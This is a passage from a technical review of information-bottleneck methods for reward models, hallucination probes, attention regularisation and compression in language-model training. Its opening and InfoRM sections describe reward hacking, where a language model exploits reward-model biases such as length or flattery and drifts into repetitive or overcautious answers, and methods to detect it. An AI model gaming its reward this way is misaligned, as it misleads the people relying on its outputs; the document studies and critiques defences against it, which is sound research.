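People's choices between answers do not show why they made them. People often prefer more thorough answers, and these tend to be longer, so a reward model can fit the data partly by rewarding length. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, call this reward misgeneralisation. It causes the most harm in the third stage of training, when the language model learns to produce whatever raises the score. People's actual approval rises with the score for a while, then falls as the score keeps rising, and the answers become repetitive or excessively cautious. This is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward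 models and still found biases involving length, flattery of the user and overconfidence, as well as new ones related to the style of particular models and the order of the answers.

### InfoRM

Miao and colleagues placed a variational bottleneck between the language model and the score. An added output layer produces a noisy T for each answer, and a small network turns T into the score. With A the preferred answer and B the rejected one, the loss is

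−log P(A preferred to B) + β · [D(p(t|A) ‖ r(t)) + D(p(t|B) ‖ r(t))]

where P comes from the two scores and the reference r(t) is a normal distribution centred on zero. Miao and colleagues write the penalised quantity as I(X;T|Y), the information about the answers beyond what the preference gives. The penalty in the loss bounds the total I(X;T) instead, but the two differ by at most 1 bit, because a choice between two answers has an entropy of at most 1 bit.

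To see overoptimisation directly, they first ran a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on its rankings of pairs of answers. In one version they reversed 25% of the rankings. They then trained a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score. With standard reward models, the gold score eventually fell while the small model's score rose, especially when some rankings had been reversed. With the bottleneck, both scores kept rising.

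With real human preferences, they trained 7-billion-parameter models and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting language models' answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM-trained model won and lost (the rest were ties):

| Opponent's reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
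| Standard, with a penalty on drift from the original language model | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
| Ensemble of several reward models | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

The advantage is large except against averaged weights on AlpacaFarm, where the two methods are nearly tied. Miao and colleagues caution that win rates judged by GPT-4 depend on the wording of its instructions.

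These results show that the whole design helps, but not why. Miao and colleagues trained the model to lower the penalty but did not estimate I(X;T). They used one tuned setting for the main comparisons and tested sensitivity to the parameters separately. The table does not compare their method with a reward model that has the same Gaussian noise but no penalty, or with one that has stronger weight decay, so the gain could come from the noise or from regularisation in general.

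### Outliers in the bottleneck

Miao and colleagues also used the bottleneck to detect overoptimisation. When they plotted T for many answers, most of those that GPT-4 judged overoptimised lay far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. This link was weak in reward models without a bottleneck. The researchers based a warning signal, the Cluster Separation Index, on this pattern. To compute it, they grouped the trained model's answers into clusters, multiplied the size of each cluster by the distance from its centre to the nearest answer from before reinforcement learning, and added up the results. During training against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

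Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended this to four language models and 15 datasets and replaced the distance with the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (t − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (t − m)

where m and C are the mean and covariance of T over the earlier model's answers. Stretching T changes the original index but leaves D² the same, so the new measure avoids the dependence on scale that troubles binning. If T is Gaussian, D² has a known distribution, and an answer counts as hacked when a value that extreme has a probability below, say, 1%. Under that assumption about 1% of normal answers will also be flagged. The 2025 version also subtracts D² from the reward during training. The usual penalty on drift compares the probabilities of individual tokens, whereas this one allows any wording as long as T stays in familiar territory. According to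 Miao and colleagues, it improved the results further. Both measures describe where answers lie in T, and neither estimates how many bits T holds.

### Which information counts as irrelevant

Answer length is relevant under the information bottleneck's definition if it helps predict the preference label. If people preferred the longer answer in 70% of pairs, length alone supplies 0.12 bits about the label. Dropping length improves the objective only if other features in T already supply those bits. Otherwise, a bottleneck tends to keep length because it predicts the label and takes few bits to encode.

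*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) introduces DIR, a method that raises the mutual information between reward scores and preferences and lowers it between the scores and attributes specified in advance, such as length. Earlier corrections handled one type of bias or only linear correlations, whereas mutual information also captures nonlinear dependence. As with the adversarial removal of gender or race, developers have to know which attribute to remove, and only an upper bound on the mutual information can guarantee that the scores no longer carry information about it.

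### What compression removed from safety reward models

Miao and colleagues inferred from better answers that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant features. Liu and Shukla (2026), in *Compression at a Cost*, looked for those features inside the network. They trained bottlenecked reward models on safety preference data at several values of β and compared the activations just before and just after the bottleneck.

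Their instrument was the sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

activation vector ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Most of the coefficients a are zero for any one input. Researchers examine the inputs that activate a direction and label the direction with a feature those inputs share, such as a threat or a polite opening. *SAFER* (2025) had already applied sparse autoencoders to reward models trained on safety preferences. Reward models suit the technique because the score is often a linear function of the last activations, which makes each direction's effect easy to calculate. If w holds the weights of that function, direction dᵢ adds aᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score.

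Liu and Shukla trained one autoencoder on each side of the bottleneck and tracked which features survived as β changed. The spurious features disappeared entirely. The features related to safety also weakened, although the models were trained to judge safety. Liu and Shukla then ran the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, across many kinds of task. Standard reward models had a higher mean score than the bottlenecked model at its best β. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produces specialised safety judges at the expense of general ones.

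The drop in performance on general tasks follows from the objective, which penalises information irrelevant to the training labels. Whether a proof is valid or a program runs does little to predict which answer people prefer in a safety dataset, so training a bottleneck on that dataset favours discarding the features that detect these properties. RewardBench then tests for them.

The safety features predict the labels, so their weakening needs another explanation. β may have been high enough that the penalty for keeping them strong outweighed the benefit. The weakening could also come from the gap between the variational penalty and the true information, which is wide for rare features. Take a neuron with noise σ = 1 whose mean is 10 for the one answer in 100 that contains a threat, and 0 for the others. With a standard normal reference, the penalty is 72 bits for the threatening answer and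 an average of 0.72 bits over all answers, yet whether an answer contains a threat amounts to only 0.08 bits of information. If the mean shrinks from 10 to 4, the average penalty falls to 0.12 bits and the neuron still carries about 0.07 bits. The feature would appear much weaker in a sparse autoencoder, although almost all of its information remains.

The reported 100% drop means that the second autoencoder found none of the spurious features, but the information could still be there, just as a hidden attribute can remain when an attacker does no better than chance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a warning that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly and leave a small part of the variation in reward unexplained even with all their features. A stronger test would be to train a classifier from scratch to detect each feature before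 and after the bottleneck.

Liu and Shukla did vary β, so their study is the most direct evidence on how stronger compression affects a reward model. They measured feature survival, not mutual information. They compared their models with standard reward models, which have neither the noise nor the penalty, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty.

Their result is compatible with InfoRM's. RewardBench tests how well a reward model ranks fixed pairs of answers, while Miao and colleagues tested what happens when a language model trains against the reward model. A reward model could rank fixed pairs slightly worse and still be harder to exploit. The training data also differed, because Miao and colleagues used preferences about helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

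Reward models can also compress without any penalty. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models fine-tuned on narrow sets of preferences. In a model built on Llama, the angle between the representations of sound and harmful answers shrank from 27.6° to 3.5° at the last token, whose activations determine the score. Averaged over all tokens, the angle narrowed by 8.5° at most. For vectors of equal length, the change from 27.6° to 3.5° reduces the largest possible difference in score about eightfold, and the scores did bunch together. This is compression in the geometric sense, like that in the binning experiments. The angle at the last token shrank whether the new data taught a preference for harm or merely for politeness, so the narrowing is not by itself a sign that a reward model has learned to prefer harm.

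### VIB-Probe

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, sometimes hallucinate, for example by describing objects that are not in the picture. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small bottleneck network to detect hallucinations from a model's internal activations, without changing the model itself. The network takes as input the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens. A typical 7-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and their outputs total more than 100,000 numbers per token. The probe compresses these to a noisy representation T of 256 neurons, and a linear layer estimates the risk of hallucination from T.

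The group tested the probe on four vision-language models. The scores below are averages over the four for a standard measure of detection (the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect):

| Benchmark | Probe on the last layer's activations | Best earlier detector | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is this object in the image?) | 94.1 | 94.3 | 95.6 |
| AMBER (objects, attributes and relations) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
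| M-HalDetect (detailed descriptions) | 70.5 | 78.5 | 80.4 |
| COCO captions | 62.6 | 64.7 | 67.3 |

The new detector outperformed the best earlier one, which reads attention patterns, by 1 to 3 points. The gains were larger on rotated, blurred or brightened images. With one vision-language model, the new detector scored 87.3 on altered POPE images, against 83.6 for the earlier detector.

When the probe's risk estimate passes a threshold, the method can also find the heads that contribute most to it, weaken them and generate the token again. In LLaVA-1.5, this cut the share of captions that mention at least one absent object from 59.3% to 44.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best competing method.

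Zhang and colleagues attribute the success to the bottleneck, and their main evidence is a comparison with the same probe trained without the penalty. Without it, the score on M-HalDetect fell from 82.4 to 71.9 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 80.8 to 67.3 for Qwen2.5-VL. But removing the penalty also removes what keeps the noise up, so training can shrink σ towards zero, as Alemi and colleagues saw at very small β, and the probe becomes nearly deterministic. Zhang and colleagues did not report a probe with fixed noise and no penalty, or one with stronger weight decay.

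Such controls matter here because the probe could easily overfit. On M-HalDetect, it had more than 100,000 inputs and trained on 80% of 3,200 annotated samples, so almost any regulariser might have helped. The group raised β gradually to 0.0003 and reported no other values. They also did not estimate I(X;T), so their only evidence that the probe filters out irrelevant information is its accuracy.

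### Noise in the attention of vision-language models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning*, put the penalty inside the vision-language model during fine-tuning. Each attention head computes a vector v, called the value, for every token, and the head's output is a weighted average of these values. Sun and colleagues replace the value of each image token with

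T = v + Δ(v) + σ·ε

where ε is standard normal noise and the network learns both the shift Δ and the noise level σ. They also scale the noise and the penalty for each token, so that image regions which receive little attention, in heads whose attention is spread thinly, get more of both. After training they switch the noise off.

The reference distribution is unusual. In an ordinary variational bottleneck it is the same for every input, and that is why the penalty is an upper bound on I(X;T). Sun and colleagues centre it on v itself, with a learned noise level σ₀. For one neuron, the penalty in nats is

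½ · [(Δ² + σ²)/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²)]

This penalty is zero whenever Δ = 0 and σ = σ₀, whatever v is. In the earlier example of two inputs at +2 and −2 with noise of 1, the standard penalty was 2.89 bits and the true information was 0.91 bits, but this penalty would be zero. It would still be zero if the noise shrank to almost nothing, provided σ₀ shrank with it. The penalty therefore limits how far fine-tuning moves a value from its starting point, but not how much information the value carries.

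Sun and colleagues tested a reference with a learned centre shared by all inputs, which is closer to a true information penalty. It averaged 60.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.3 for their design, 60.7 for that design without per-token scaling and 59.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. It trailed their design most on MuirBench, whose questions involve several images (34.6 against 38.4). On each of the two tests that involve reading text and charts, it trailed by less than a point.

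Results on individual benchmarks were mixed. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 47.4% for one model and from 39.8% to 43.6% for another. On MMStar, the second model's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.8%. On the POPE hallucination test, the three models gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points. The method also reduced attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens that draw a large share of the attention. The proportion of layers with sinks fell from 46.9% to 40.6%, equivalent to 15 layers falling to 13 in a 32-layer model.

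The group tried several maximum values of β and chose 0.0001. In a separate test, the method worked best when applied to the layers between 60% and 80% of the network's depth, while applying it to all layers lowered the average score. But they used a β of 0.0004 for the wide ranges of layers and 0.00008 for the narrow ones, so the lower score may have come from the stronger penalty. Their ablations do not include noise without a penalty or different amounts of weight decay. They measured the geometry of the activations but did not estimate mutual information.

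### Penalising the reasoning text

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can itself serve as T. Text is discrete, so its information is finite without any added noise. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus β times the cost

C(T) = −Σ log₂ Q(tokenₖ | earlier tokens)

where Q is a reference language model that does not see the question. A token that Q predicts with 99% probability costs 0.01 bits, and one that it predicts with 1% probability costs 6.6 bits. A plain limit on length would charge both the same.

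The average penalty is an upper bound on I(X;T), because I(X;T) is at most H(T), and H(T) is at most the cross-entropy under Q. The gap is the randomness left in the text once the question is known, plus the mismatch between Q and the distribution of texts the model writes. Changing β trades accuracy against brevity. A shorter text shows only that the bound has fallen, not that I(X;T) has.

### Compression during language-model training

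The studies above impose a penalty, but Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, measured compression in language models trained with no information term in the objective. They conclude that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token, is a form of lossy compression, like that used for MP3 files, and that it approaches the best possible trade-off.

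Binning every neuron would need far too much memory in a model with thousands of neurons per layer, so they used a cheaper method, the soft-entropy estimator:

1. Rescale each activation vector to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
2. Draw 100 random reference points on the unit sphere.
3. Compute the cosine between the vector and each point, and convert the cosines into 100 probabilities that sum to 1, with the highest for the closest points.
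4. Average these probabilities over all vectors and compute the entropy of the result.
5. Do the same for the vectors that share a label, such as the same current token, and subtract the average of these entropies.

The label for X is the current token, or a sequence of two to four tokens ending with it. The label for Y is the token or sequence that follows. Conklin and colleagues average the results over layers and divide by log₂ 100, so a value of 1 equals about 6.6 bits.

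They ran 10,000 text samples through each checkpoint of OLMo2, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about both the current token and the next token first rose. Then, as the prediction loss levelled off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported the same two phases in 2017. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. In the 7-billion model, the pattern also held with different text and with 50 reference points instead of 100, although the values changed.

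### How far the estimator supports the claims

The estimate is the mutual information between the label and one of the 100 points, drawn at random for each vector with the computed probabilities. By the data processing inequality, it cannot exceed the information the vector contains about the label, apart from sampling error, so it is in effect a lower bound. A fall in the estimate therefore does not show that the vectors are losing information about the label.

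Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a language model gives every prompt its own vector. The exact activations therefore identify the current token at every checkpoint, and the true amount of information they carry about it stays constant. The highest token-level estimate that Conklin and colleagues found in any finished model was 0.15, or about 1 bit, far less than it takes to identify a token. Their curves show how well tokens separate by direction at the resolution of 100 blurred reference points, so the estimate would fall if vectors drifted towards a common direction, just as it would if tokens merged. As with binning, the curves describe geometry, and "forgetting" is a misleading name for a fall in them.

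The claim that compression is close to optimal depends on the limit Conklin and colleagues compare it with. They could feasibly compute the true trade-off curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they used the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) instead and defined optimality as the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T). They acknowledge that this line is looser than the true limit. The true curve follows such a line when the input determines the label (see the last section), but the current token rarely determines the next.

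A further problem, which the paper does not discuss, is that the data processing inequality gives this line only if T contains information about Y solely through X. Here X is a label of one to four tokens, while T depends on up to 512 tokens of context. For example, the word "the" appears in every kind of text. If its vector also reflects the topic, the vector helps predict the next word using information that did not come from the label "the". The estimate of I(T;Y) can then exceed that of I(X;T) without being wrong, so the line is not a limit.

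Sampling also distorts the estimates when labels are rare. If every label occurs only once in the sample, the entropy for a label is the entropy of a single vector's 100 probabilities, and its average is the same whether the labels describe the preceding tokens or the following ones. The two estimates are then identical and the ratio is exactly 1, even for an untrained network. This could partly explain why models came closer to the line when the labels were longer runs of tokens, which Conklin and colleagues interpret as better compression of context. Runs of four tokens often occur only once. Conklin and colleagues call those estimates noisy, and some of them cross the line. They rely mainly on runs of one to three tokens, whose estimates settle by about 5,000 samples, but three-token runs are rarer than single tokens and will show some of the same effect.

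The two phases also did not appear in every model. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model expanded, then moved slowly away from the line. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress well. But in Pythia, another family with public checkpoints, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion one was still expanding late in training. The researchers attribute this to the amount of data, since Pythia models saw only about 7.5% as many tokens as OLMo2. Both explanations are plausible, but together they can fit almost any result.

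Across 47 finished models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, compared with 0.08 for information about the next token alone. Information about human preferences, which Conklin and colleagues measured by labelling answers as preferred or rejected, had a higher correlation, 0.76. They note that the preferred answers in their data are often also the more correct ones, which may explain much of this correlation. The ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions (0.07), but preference information did to some extent (0.39).

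These correlations could hold even if the estimates are not correct in bits, because a consistent measure of geometry could also predict performance. But the 47 models come from only six families, so they are not independent cases, and newer models may be better on every measure at once. Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but leave testing this to future work. No one deliberately varied the ratio during training, so the data cannot show whether a penalty that raised it would improve a model.
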